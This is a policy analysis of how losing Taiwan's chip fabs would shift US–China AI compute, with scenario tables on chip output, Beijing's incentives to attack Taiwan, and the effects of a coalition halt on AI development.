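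China's share is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's figure of 10 per cent would give China 5.3 million of the 53 million chips, but a count by source reaches only about 3.5 million. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside the country. Huawei and the other Chinese designers should add about 1.1 million in 2026, and smuggling and legal imports perhaps 0.4 million. The gap may exist because the 10 per cent does not yet reflect the very large American deliveries of late 2026. The model starts China with 4 million, which leaves some room for uncounted smuggled chips.

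The coalition therefore starts with 9.5 times as much compute as China. This ratio somewhat understates the coalition's lead because it counts only the coalition's chips in the United States. It also leaves out the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, most of which they would presumably lose in a war.

### What the model assumes

The cutoff begins on 1 January 2027 and lasts for all five years, which is longer than most of the scenarios for a blockade but plausible if the fabs are damaged. The other assumptions are:

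- **Wear.** Each side loses 15 per cent of its chips a year, an average life of six to seven years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figure is controversial.
- **Imports.** China gets no more foreign chips or memory, legal or smuggled.
- **Chinese output in 2027.** China makes 1 million H100-equivalents. The Ascends that Huawei can build with Chinese memory in 2026 come to about 500,000, and growing memory production and other designers could double that.
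- **Slow Chinese growth.** Output rises by half each year. That gives 1.5 million in 2028, in line with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei could make about 1 million that year with roughly two thirds of China's high-bandwidth memory.
- **Fast Chinese growth.** Output reaches 15 million in 2030. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, in which China has 18 times as much wafer capacity for this memory as at the end of 2026, gives Huawei alone 12 to 18 million. The 25 million for 2031 is an extrapolation.
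- **Fast Arizona ramp.** TSMC's American site supplies 1 million H100-equivalents in the first year, much more once packaging plants open in 2028, and 30 million by 2031. That would take three fabs of 20,000 wafers a month, all working on AI chips, and enough Korean memory for every one of them.
- **Slow Arizona ramp.** Packaging opens late, the newer fabs are delayed, and makers of phones and other products keep half of the first fab's wafers.
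- **Loss of fabs on both sides.** Neither side makes any AI chips for five years.

| New chips, millions of H100-equivalents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, slow | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| China, fast | 1 | 2.5 | 6 | 15 | 25 |
| Arizona, slow | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Arizona, fast | 1 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 30 |

### Five years without Taiwan

With a fast Arizona ramp, the coalition has 38 × 0.85 + 1 = 33.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. China has 4 × 0.85 + 1 = 4.4 million, so the coalition has 7.6 times as much compute. The table lists the coalition-to-China ratio for each year.

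| Coalition's compute as a multiple of China's | End of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow China, fast Arizona | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Fast China, slow Arizona | 9.5 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| No fabs on either side | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

China gains on the coalition whenever its own fabs survive, even if the Arizona plants do well. In 2028 the American plants would make only just enough chips to replace those that wear out, so the coalition would end the year with the same 33 million H100-equivalents it started with. With slow Chinese growth, the coalition's compute then settles at about six times China's. With fast Chinese growth and a slow ramp in Arizona, China overtakes the coalition during 2031, with 46 million H100-equivalents to 31 million.

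If neither the coalition nor China could make chips, the ratio between their compute stocks would not change, because both would shrink at the same rate. By 2031 the coalition would have 17 million H100-equivalents and China 1.8 million.

The coalition's loss looks larger when compared with the compute it would have had in peacetime. Epoch AI estimates that additions of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with some signs of slowing that are not statistically significant. At that rate the United States would add about 56 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and end the year with around 18 times as much compute as China. The cutoff would stop the US lead from widening before it reduced the existing lead.

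The result depends more on Chinese growth than on how fast Arizona ramps up. If Arizona ramps up fast, the coalition has 5.9 times as much compute as China in 2031 if Chinese growth is slow, but only 1.7 times as much if it is fast. If Arizona ramps up slowly and Chinese growth is also slow, the ratio is 2.4. China overtakes the coalition only if Chinese growth is fast and Arizona ramps up slowly. Chinese growth depends mainly on memory, at least until about 2028.

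The other assumptions matter less. If 25 per cent of chips wore out each year, China would overtake the coalition a year earlier in the coalition's worst case, but the ratio in the coalition's best case would barely change. If China started with 5.3 million instead of 4 million, the ratio would be noticeably lower in 2027 but no more than 0.3 lower in 2031.

The fast Chinese case is doubtful in a war. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario does not account for a conflict, and China's fabs still use Dutch, Japanese and American machines that need foreign parts. A government at war might also want SMIC's wafers for weapons. The model also overstates the quality of China's chips, because it counts an Ascend's rated arithmetic performance. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

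However, the model understates how useful Huawei's chips are for running AI systems, which often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 output would be worth 2.8 million H100s instead of about 1 million.

This comparison leaves out two sources of chips that would help the coalition. Some finished chips would already be in warehouses and on ships outside Taiwan when the cutoff began. One month's deliveries at the 2026 rate come to about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, more than Arizona could finish in the whole first year. Samsung's Korean fabs might also take over some production after a few years of redesign.

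### Does China's dependence on Taiwan protect the American lead?

In the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, Baram Sosis suggests that the United States might keep a good part of its compute advantage after a cutoff, because China also relies on Taiwan for much of its compute. In a war, the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, and it would still have TSMC's Arizona fab and whatever Intel could make. Sosis is uncertain about this, expects Chinese chip production to suffer less from a war than Taiwan's, and thinks the balance depends on how quickly American production grows compared with Chinese production.

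The model mostly supports the conclusion for the first two or three years, but the coalition stays ahead mainly because it starts with so many more chips, rather than because China depends on Taiwan. In a 2027 cutoff, China would lose roughly half a million H100-equivalents of smuggled chips and legal imports, while the coalition would lose about 55 million. American export rules already deny China most of the chips a war would cut off, so Sosis's argument gets weaker as those rules tighten.

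In another study, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. This is only weak support for Sosis, because the study covers chips of all kinds across the whole economy, and China's factories put enormous numbers of them into phones, appliances and cars. A country can suffer badly from a shortage of those chips and still make its own AI processors.

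Sosis also considers attacks on both sides' fabs. China could try to disable the American ones with cyberattacks, the United States would probably retaliate, and perhaps nobody would be left making chips. The larger American stock might then be an advantage. This matches the model, where the loss of all fabs is the only one of the three cases in which the coalition keeps its full lead of 9.5 to 1.

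If the fabs survive, China might use a blockade to extract concessions. Washington might agree to loosen export controls to end it, especially if American leaders did not take advanced AI very seriously. The Council on Foreign Relations has calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. They would also increase China's compute stock in the model by about 75 per cent, so such a settlement could help Chinese AI more than several years of war would.

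### The argument from AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, race to superintelligence. In *Why America Wins*, the group explains that it expects the United States to lead because the country has more compute and because TSMC is within the American sphere of influence.

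Another forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, examines how losing Taiwan's fabs would affect this race. It uses the scenario's figures, in which OpenBrain performs 6.4 × 10^26 operations a month in May 2025 and DeepCent performs 7.2 × 10^25, a ratio of about nine. OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold, so the two would be equal in January 2031 even without a war. An invasion cuts the flow of new chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18, while DeepCent's compute keeps growing at the same rate. Each government may also give its leading company the chips of its domestic rivals, which multiplies that company's compute by 2.5.

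The post models the race under two rules for how compute turns into progress. Under the first, progress rises with the square root of compute, so a company with nine times the compute progresses three times as fast. The United States then stays ahead despite the invasion unless China steals OpenBrain's leading model. If China steals it in January 2027, the American lead shrinks to eight months with a November 2026 invasion and to three months with a March invasion.

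Under the second rule, progress is proportional to compute, as it might be once AI systems do the research themselves. The simulation again includes the theft, at which point it credits DeepCent with all of OpenBrain's work to date. If the invasion happens in November 2026, the two companies have done equal amounts of work by October 2028, less than two years later.

Both invasion dates have passed without a war, but the argument could apply to a later invasion. Its weakest assumption is that DeepCent's compute would grow fivefold. Growth at that rate would take China from 4 million H100-equivalents to 20 million during 2027, which would need more than 16 million new chips, while Chinese fabs might make one million. Even in the fast Chinese case, the country's compute never grows much more than twofold in a year. Part of the scenario's fivefold growth presumably came from foreign chips, which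 an invasion would cut off.

The post also underestimates the American loss. Because Arizona's processors could not be packaged, the flow of new chips would fall at least 50-fold in the first year, rather than 12- to 18-fold. This error matters less than the other one, since the American lead in those years comes from old chips. With both corrections, China could catch up in compute around the end of 2030 at the earliest, and with slow growth it would not catch up within the five years.

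Model theft is the more troubling part of the argument for a halt. A stolen model would immediately give China the coalition's best work, regardless of what had happened to Taiwan's fabs, and a coalition that had stopped training would not regain its lead.

### Whether American fabs would come in time

President Trump has said he expects the United States to account for half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that new American plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition between the United States and China reaches a decisive stage. She cites labour and water shortages in Arizona and the speed at which AI models improve. She also notes that much of an AI system besides the processor comes from Taiwan, where Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 suppliers. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*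 likewise says it will take time before Arizona supplies a substantial part of what is needed.

Hsiao is clearly right about a cutoff in the next two years. Even the fast ramp would supply only 12 million H100-equivalents in 2029, about a fifth of what the United States could otherwise have expected to add in 2027. Supply would be even lower if the loss of 150 suppliers also delayed the assembly of finished systems.

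Her test assumes that the coalition is racing China to finish a model, which it would not be doing under a halt. It would only need enough new chips to replace worn-out ones for as long as the halt lasted. If 15 per cent wore out each year, its present stock would need 5 to 6 million replacements a year. The fast ramp would nearly meet that need in 2028, and even the slow one would meet it by 2031, when the remaining stock would be smaller. Delays to American fabs would be a much more serious problem if the halt collapsed and the coalition had to start training again.

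### Why a cutoff would not contain China

A long cutoff would slow frontier AI everywhere. Sosis mentions one estimate that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The second looks too pessimistic for AI now that TSMC has a working fab in Arizona. The AI 2027 forecast attributes about half of past AI progress to more compute and half to better algorithms. If the world's compute stopped growing, progress might therefore fall to half its former speed, or somewhat less because researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments.

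However, a coalition that had already halted would have little progress left to lose. Only China's slowdown would matter much, and it would be modest because China would lose only its remaining chip imports. Under the square-root rule, a country with a sixth of America's compute makes progress about 40 per cent as fast as America would if it were racing. That slower pace would be a severe handicap in a race with America, but not if America had halted.

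China's total compute is therefore a better guide to containment than the ratio. The figures below assume that China uses a tenth of its chips for a single 290-day training run, at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Situation | China's stock, H100-equivalents | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 4 million | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2031, no fabs on either side | 1.8 million | 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP |
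| 2031, slow Chinese growth | 13 million | 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 2031, fast Chinese growth | 46 million | 4.6 × 10^28 FLOP |

Each of these is more than a thousand times the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Even if China lost all its fabs, it would have about as much compute in 2031 as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's total at 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI split that compute about evenly between research and serving a billion users. Chinese researchers would also have had five more years to improve their algorithms.

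Gathering a tenth of a country's chips for one run would be difficult, but China already has sites large enough to be useful. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, but at the same 40 per cent of peak speed it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a year. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would cut the time to about seven months.

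The coalition would meanwhile rely on the chips it already had. It would need them to run its existing models, including any it used for defence, and to make a threat to resume training believable. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. A government could reassign that compute in an emergency, which would give the coalition some slack. But the coalition would have fewer chips to spare each year until Arizona could replace them as fast as they wore out. It also could no longer offer China access to TSMC in return for joining the halt.

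## Does cutting China off from TSMC make an attack more likely?

Cutting China off from TSMC has probably made an attack on Taiwan slightly more likely, because in a war the United States would now lose roughly a hundred times as many new AI chips as China would. But AI chips are still a small part of Beijing's reasons for and against a war. That could change if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI was about to give the United States a decisive military advantage. This applies to the present race, in which no government has agreed to a halt.

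### Beijing's choice as a comparison

Attacking now is better for Beijing than waiting if:

Political gain + value of denial − cost of war > value of waiting

The political gain from an attack is what ruling Taiwan is worth to Beijing, multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. The value of denial is what China gains by keeping Taiwan's chips from the United States. The harm to China from a war includes military losses, economic damage, the risk of nuclear escalation and losing its own supply of Taiwanese chips. If China waits, it might get Taiwan without a war, and it could still attack later with a stronger military.

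Nobody can measure these things, but made-up numbers help to show how much each argument matters. Suppose ruling Taiwan is worth 100 to Beijing and an attack has an even chance of success, so the expected political gain is 50. Suppose also that China would lose 500 if America gained a decisive advantage in AI. If a war made that outcome 2 percentage points less likely, the lower risk would be worth 10 to China. Finally, suppose China would lose 100 from a war while its companies can buy freely from TSMC and 90 once they can't, and that waiting is worth 30.

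From the third row down, each row changes one number in the row for a China cut off from TSMC.

| Situation | Political gain | Denial | Cost of war | Result of attacking | Result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China buys freely from TSMC | 50 | 10 | 100 | −40 | 30 |
| China is cut off from TSMC | 50 | 10 | 90 | −30 | 30 |
| Beijing fears a decisive American advantage | 50 | 75 | 90 | 35 | 30 |
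| Beijing doubts its own military | 30 | 10 | 90 | −50 | 30 |
| Beijing is sure the United States would fight | 50 | 10 | 140 | −80 | 30 |
| Peaceful unification looks hopeless | 50 | 10 | 90 | −30 | 10 |
| American fabs will soon replace Taiwan's | 50 | 10 | 90 | −30 | 25 |

With these numbers, cutting China off reduces the advantage of waiting from 70 to 60, which does not change the decision. Fear of American dominance does change it, because in that row Beijing thinks a war would make a decisive American lead 15 percentage points less likely. If China could still buy from TSMC, the same fear would give an attack a result of 25, and waiting would remain slightly better. Dependence on TSMC therefore restrains Beijing only when its other reasons for and against attacking are almost evenly balanced.

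Even the saving of 10 may be too high, because AI chips can account for little of the 11 per cent of GDP that Bloomberg Economics expects China to lose in the first year of a war.

### Ben Thompson's case for keeping China dependent

Ben Thompson, an American technology analyst who has lived in Taipei off and on for over two decades, thinks the United States should let China buy the chips it most wants. He made the case in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in his newsletter Stratechery in February 2025.

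Thompson argues that for years the United States and China both had a strong reason to avoid a war, because both needed TSMC and a war would almost certainly have damaged its fabs. When the first Trump administration barred Huawei from TSMC in 2020, he warned that cutting China off would weaken this deterrent. By 2025 China was learning to manage with SMIC's fabs, Huawei's chips and unusually efficient AI models, while the American AI industry depended completely on Taiwan.

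China had good reasons to wait before attacking Taiwan, because its position improved every year. Its military had overtaken Taiwan's, its factories dominated world manufacturing, and Russia could supply it with oil and food overland. Thompson thinks the prospect of powerful American military AI reverses this. If the United States is about to get such AI while China is cut off from the chips it needs to build its own, China does better by attacking early, while American AI still depends on Taiwan.

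China could destroy TSMC's fabs with missiles, without invading, as Thompson pointed out in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* in January 2026. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replied that nuclear weapons never depended on factories within easy reach of a rival's missiles. He argued that if only the United States had AI that made it militarily unassailable, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC.

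Thompson therefore wants to make China need TSMC again. The United States would let Huawei and other Chinese companies order from TSMC and buy Nvidia's best chips. Huawei would then send fewer orders to SMIC and have less reason to rush to develop Chinese alternatives. Washington would also close the loopholes in its ban on chipmaking equipment to keep SMIC from catching up. American subsidies would pay for new fabs for older chips and for AI chips made by Intel. Thompson acknowledges in Stratechery that the plan would "unleash" Chinese AI, and he calls some of his own ideas dangerous.

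Selling chips to China under the plan would give it more to lose from a war, and building fabs in the United States would reduce what China could gain by denying Americans Taiwan's chips. The American fabs are the safer part of the plan because they don't require Beijing's cooperation.

One difficulty for Thompson is that American data centres would keep their chips if TSMC were destroyed, so an attack would not remove an advantage the United States already had. It would come too late to stop a decisive American breakthrough that was a few months away, and Beijing would have little reason for alarm if the breakthrough were decades away. His argument is strongest if Chinese leaders expect the breakthrough in perhaps two to five years and think it depends on new chips.

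### Four replies to Thompson

Sherry Hsiao argues in a Council on Foreign Relations article on Taiwan's stakes in the AI race that the race has changed Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing. China wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed, and Xi Jinping has tied his personal legacy to getting it. In May 2026 he told President Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries. Hsiao adds that if Xi mainly wanted the fabs, he would hardly be preparing to stop Chinese companies from using them.

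Hsiao's evidence that chips are not Beijing's main motive is a good reply to anyone who thinks China would invade to capture the fabs. But Thompson's worry is that China would destroy them, and China has less reason to spare TSMC if it can manage without it. Hsiao's evidence also supports Thompson's claim that chips no longer deter Beijing much.

It also raises a practical problem for Thompson's plan: China may refuse to depend on TSMC again. Thompson welcomed the American decision to allow some Nvidia sales to China, but Beijing then withheld approval for most of the H200s. Chinese leaders have good reason to be wary, because Washington has tightened its export rules repeatedly since 2020, and a future president could suddenly cut off Huawei once it depended on TSMC again. Even if Chinese companies did go back to TSMC, the Chinese government would probably keep paying for SMIC's expansion.

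A missile strike on TSMC would give up the political gain, since it would not put Taiwan under Chinese rule. In the table's terms, a strike made out of fear of American AI would score 0 for unification and 75 for denial. It would be better than waiting only if China's losses scored below 45, half the figure for an invasion. Fewer Chinese people would die in a strike alone, but it would still risk war with the United States. In January 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the loss of Taiwan's chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse", according to The Straits Times. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for using its armed forces. The United States could also destroy SMIC's fabs in response.

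The last reply, from Amodei, is that selling chips to China would strengthen a rival. It clearly would, and Thompson accepts this in exchange for a lower risk of war.

The case for the trade may be stronger than he claims. A China with more compute would have less reason to fear a decisive American advantage, and that fear counts for far more in the table than dependence on TSMC. If chip sales reduced the value of denial from 75 to 40 and also restored the full cost of war, the result of an attack would fall from 35 to −10, mostly because China would be less afraid. But the same sales would make American leaders more afraid of Chinese AI, and they too might consider an attack.

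### The silicon shield and Arizona

People who say chips protect Taiwan can mean either that China won't attack because it would lose too much, or that the United States will defend the island because American industry can't do without its chips. Asia Times credits the term "silicon shield" to a 2000 article by the journalist Craig Addison, who was writing about American protection.

Mark Liu, when he was TSMC's chairman, said that semiconductors would neither cause nor prevent an invasion. The news site Domino Theory quotes him alongside Chien-Huei Wu of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, who thinks China would invade out of nationalism. Export controls have weakened whatever restraint chips placed on China. The column in The Straits Times makes the same point as Thompson, that by restricting exports Washington may have left China with less to lose from disrupting the chip supply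 America relies on.

TSMC's move to Arizona barely changes what China would lose in a war, because American rules keep the most advanced chips from Chinese buyers wherever TSMC makes them. But it will reduce what China could gain, because cutting off Taiwan will hurt the United States less once Arizona can finish large numbers of AI chips.

People disagree about how TSMC's Arizona fabs affect America's commitment to defend Taiwan. The usual worry in Taiwan is that the United States will have less reason to fight if it has its own fabs. President Trump has given some grounds for this worry. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he often says chip production could and should move to the United States, and that he has hinted he is reluctant to defend a place "9,500 miles away". He discussed a planned $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan with Xi, then froze it and said it could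 serve as a bargaining chip.

By contrast, Ketagalan Media (2026), a publication about Taiwan, argues that American factories and TSMC's are becoming parts of one production system, which gives Washington more reason to prevent any disruption.

Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, agrees that this could happen and thinks it would be a disaster. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (10 November 2026), he welcomes TSMC's investment in America but warns that it may come to look like a large bribe. The money could give the United States a sizeable economic interest in protecting Taiwan and help draw it into a war with China, a nuclear power that cares far more about the island. In his view, protecting factories in Taiwan cannot justify American intervention.

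His think tank, Defense Priorities, had taken the same position two years earlier. *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) adds that belief in the shield has probably contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending. If so, the shield could make Taiwan easier to attack even while it makes American help more likely.

Goldstein and Ketagalan are probably right about the next few years, because until Arizona can package its own chips, every new wafer made there gives the United States more to lose if Taiwan is cut off. Once Arizona can package them, that reason to defend the island will weaken, so the usual worry is probably right about the years after that.

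Chip production in Arizona could make an attack more or less likely, depending on how much Beijing fears American AI. In the row for a China cut off from TSMC, denying America Taiwan's chips is worth only 10 to Beijing. Suppose production in Arizona removed all of that value, but Beijing's expected losses from war also fell by 20 because Beijing no longer expected America to fight. An attack would become more attractive by 10. If Beijing feared a decisive American advantage, denial would be worth 75, and the same changes would make an attack less attractive.

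### From a shield to a target

The Arizona fabs could also increase the danger before they reduce it. In *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, on the national security site Lawfare, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that American dependence on Taiwan gives China a shrinking window in which an attack might let it both take the island and level the AI race. They argue that an attack would help China much less in the race once American fabs can work independently, which they think is unlikely before 2030.

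They add that several political dates fall within the window. Xi has told the military to be ready for an invasion by 2027, and the Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader. Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028. Some heads of AI companies also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, in about the same period.

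But this coincidence of dates is only weak evidence that an attack is coming. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves say politics will remain Beijing's main consideration, and they list several reasons for Xi to wait. China's economy is fragile, corruption scandals have raised doubts about the military's readiness, and its forces have little combat experience. Chinese leaders may also think talk of AGI is exaggerated. Many Chinese companies focus on putting AI into robots and other products, and some researchers are trying approaches that don't rely on large language models.

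The window also matters only if denial is valuable. In the table, the loss from letting the window close is 5, assuming Beijing isn't yet very worried. If it were, the loss from the same delay could be several times larger.

### RAND's framework for preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine whether AI could lead to a preventive attack, meaning one made now to stop a rival from gaining an advantage later. They conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think war is more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent somebody else's.

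Their framework has four variables, as Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, explains:

- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, or expect the rival to make extreme demands once it is stronger

The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, with a lasting benefit for whoever gets it first. If the technology spreads slowly through the economy and the military, a country that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack. One way to reduce the danger is to make attacks less effective by spreading data centres out, protecting them and building spare ones.

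The framework gives mixed results for Taiwan. Stopping TSMC would sharply reduce the supply of new chips but do little about those already in use, and the damage would be enormous. American chip supply is also about as far from the RAND remedy as it could be, since so much of it depends on one company on one island. Inevitability may be the most worrying variable, because a Chinese leader who already expected to fight over Taiwan one day would need only a reason to do it sooner, and AI could provide one.

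The preventive motive is more dangerous in Taiwan's case than in the cases RAND mainly considers, because it adds to China's older and already strong motive for taking the island. A country that bombed its rival's data centres would gain only delay, whereas China might also gain Taiwan. The risk of an attack on Taiwan may therefore be higher than the low probability of a purely preventive war suggests.

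The finding about monopolies suggests that the United States, which leads, might be the more likely attacker. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a September 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security that suggested such strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. This is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents and hazards, so it may leave out qualifications in the original report. Still, such proposals could make Beijing more afraid of what the United States would do with a decisive lead.

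### How afraid Beijing would have to be

A simple rule connects this fear to the decision to attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model a state that sees its rival gaining a decisive advantage and doesn't know whether the rival would use it to threaten the state's survival. The state holds back as long as:

p ≤ c / V

Here p is the probability that the rival would abuse its advantage, c is the loss from fighting a preventive war, and V is the loss if the abuse happens. If c is 50 and V is 500, the war is worth fighting only if the abuse is more than 10 per cent likely.

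In a war over Taiwan, the political gain lowers China's net cost, and giving up the benefits of waiting raises it. If China is cut off from TSMC, the net cost is 90 − 50 + 30 = 70, so the threshold is 70 / 500, or 14 per cent. If China could buy freely from TSMC, the threshold would be 16 per cent. On these made-up numbers, cutting China off lowers the threshold by just two percentage points. It might also raise p by widening the American lead.

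The rule assumes that a war would remove the danger completely. An attack on Taiwan would not, since the United States would keep its existing chips. If an attack removed only half the danger, a China cut off from TSMC would need to believe that a disastrous American advantage was at least 28 per cent likely before attacking.

That condition is hard to meet, because Beijing would have to believe several things at once. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other governments. If Beijing thought these 30, 50 and 40 per cent likely, each assuming the one before, it would put the chance of all three at 6 per cent. But its fear could rise quickly if AI systems visibly began to improve themselves, since that would raise the first two estimates together.

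Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give other reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. They argue that leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless research. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into a war. AI capabilities are hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so each side might overestimate its chance of winning.

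A war could also begin for unrelated reasons and then become a war about AI. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that leaders might not realise AI's importance until a conflict is under way, and then attack fabs and data centres they would otherwise have left alone.

### What China appears to intend

Little available evidence suggests that Beijing is planning an early invasion. The latest unclassified American intelligence assessment, quoted in spring 2026 by The Straits Times, says Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. This is compatible with Xi's order to be ready by 2027, because a government can want the ability to invade without having decided to use it. Plans can change, though, and the quoted passage doesn't cover a quarantine, a blockade or missile strikes.

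Bettors were more pessimistic. In late April 2026, prices on the prediction market Polymarket implied a 20 per cent chance that China would invade by the end of 2027, or a little over 1 per cent a month if the risk was spread evenly. No invasion has happened, so the same monthly risk would leave a chance of about 13 or 14 per cent for the 13 months from December 2026. This estimate relies on an old price, and a newer forecast could differ. The price was also probably too high, because anyone betting against an invasion had to lock up money for 20 months to earn a modest return.

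China's military exercises, like the coast guard patrols of June 2026, show that it is becoming more able to act against Taiwan, but they show little about when it might. In April 2025 its forces practised strikes on ports and energy facilities, and in late December 2025 they rehearsed closing Taiwan's main ports.

China has so far mostly used its military to respond to Taiwan's politics and trade measures to respond to chip controls. It held large exercises in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei, in May 2024 after President Lai took office, and in December 2025 after the United States announced a large arms sale to Taiwan. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States.

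That pattern comes from a period when Chinese leaders apparently saw little danger of a decisive American advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. But it also predicts that China will watch American AI projects closely, and says American security is probably too weak to hide technical progress from Chinese intelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore change their minds quickly if the evidence changed.

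If cutting China off from TSMC did raise the risk of an attack, China would be more likely to start with a quarantine of Taiwan's chip exports than with missiles. A quarantine could cut off much of America's supply of new chips while leaving the fabs intact, and it would hurt China far less than an invasion would.

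## How a halt would change the incentives around Taiwan

A halt would probably make China less likely to attack Taiwan over AI, since China could keep developing AI while its main rival paused. But the coalition would gain a reason to use force against China. If Chinese companies kept training larger models, the coalition would have to either let the halt fail or try to stop them, and Taiwan would be China's easiest target for retaliation.

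### Beijing's fear of an American lead

In the present race, Chinese leaders who expected AI to give the United States a decisive military advantage might want to cut off American access to TSMC before that happened. They would lose most of that motive if they believed the coalition had really stopped. Waiting would also become more attractive, because Chinese developers could catch up with American ones and then overtake them.

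Beijing may not fear an AGI breakthrough much at present. War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees one as a serious medium-term threat requiring extreme measures. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes AGI as rising on Beijing's list of AI priorities but not as the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. If this is right, a halt would mainly be insurance against Beijing becoming more afraid later.

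It would also be hard to convince Beijing that the halt was real. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest ones are easy to spot from their size and power use. But a data centre serving users with an existing model may look much like one training a new model. To tell them apart, inspectors would probably need ongoing physical access to the chips. Chips that could securely report their own use are perhaps two to five years away.

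The coalition could invite Chinese inspectors into its data centres without asking for any access in China. The inspectors might learn a good deal about American technology, and the coalition would gain only a calmer Chinese government. That could still be worthwhile if the alternative was a frightened government deciding whether to attack Taiwan.

Even perfect inspections could not show that the coalition would stay stopped. The coalition could use a tenth of its 38 million H100-equivalents to repeat the largest training run that China could complete in 290 days, and it would need only about a month. Scher and colleagues point out that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the plants that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure. Dismantling them would reassure Beijing far more, but the coalition could then no longer threaten to resume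 development if China refused to stop.

Beijing's belief in the halt matters a great deal in the made-up scores used earlier for its choice. Both halt rows assume that the United States needs fewer Taiwanese chips and is therefore less likely to fight, which lowers China's expected war losses from 90 to 70. If Beijing believes in the halt, the value of waiting also rises from 30 to 50.

| Situation | Political gain | Denial | Cost of war | Result of attacking | Result of waiting |
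|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, Beijing not very worried | 50 | 10 | 90 | −30 | 30 |
| Race, Beijing fears a decisive American lead | 50 | 75 | 90 | 35 | 30 |
| Halt that Beijing believes in | 50 | 0 | 70 | −20 | 50 |
| Halt that a fearful Beijing takes for a trick | 50 | 75 | 70 | 55 | 30 |

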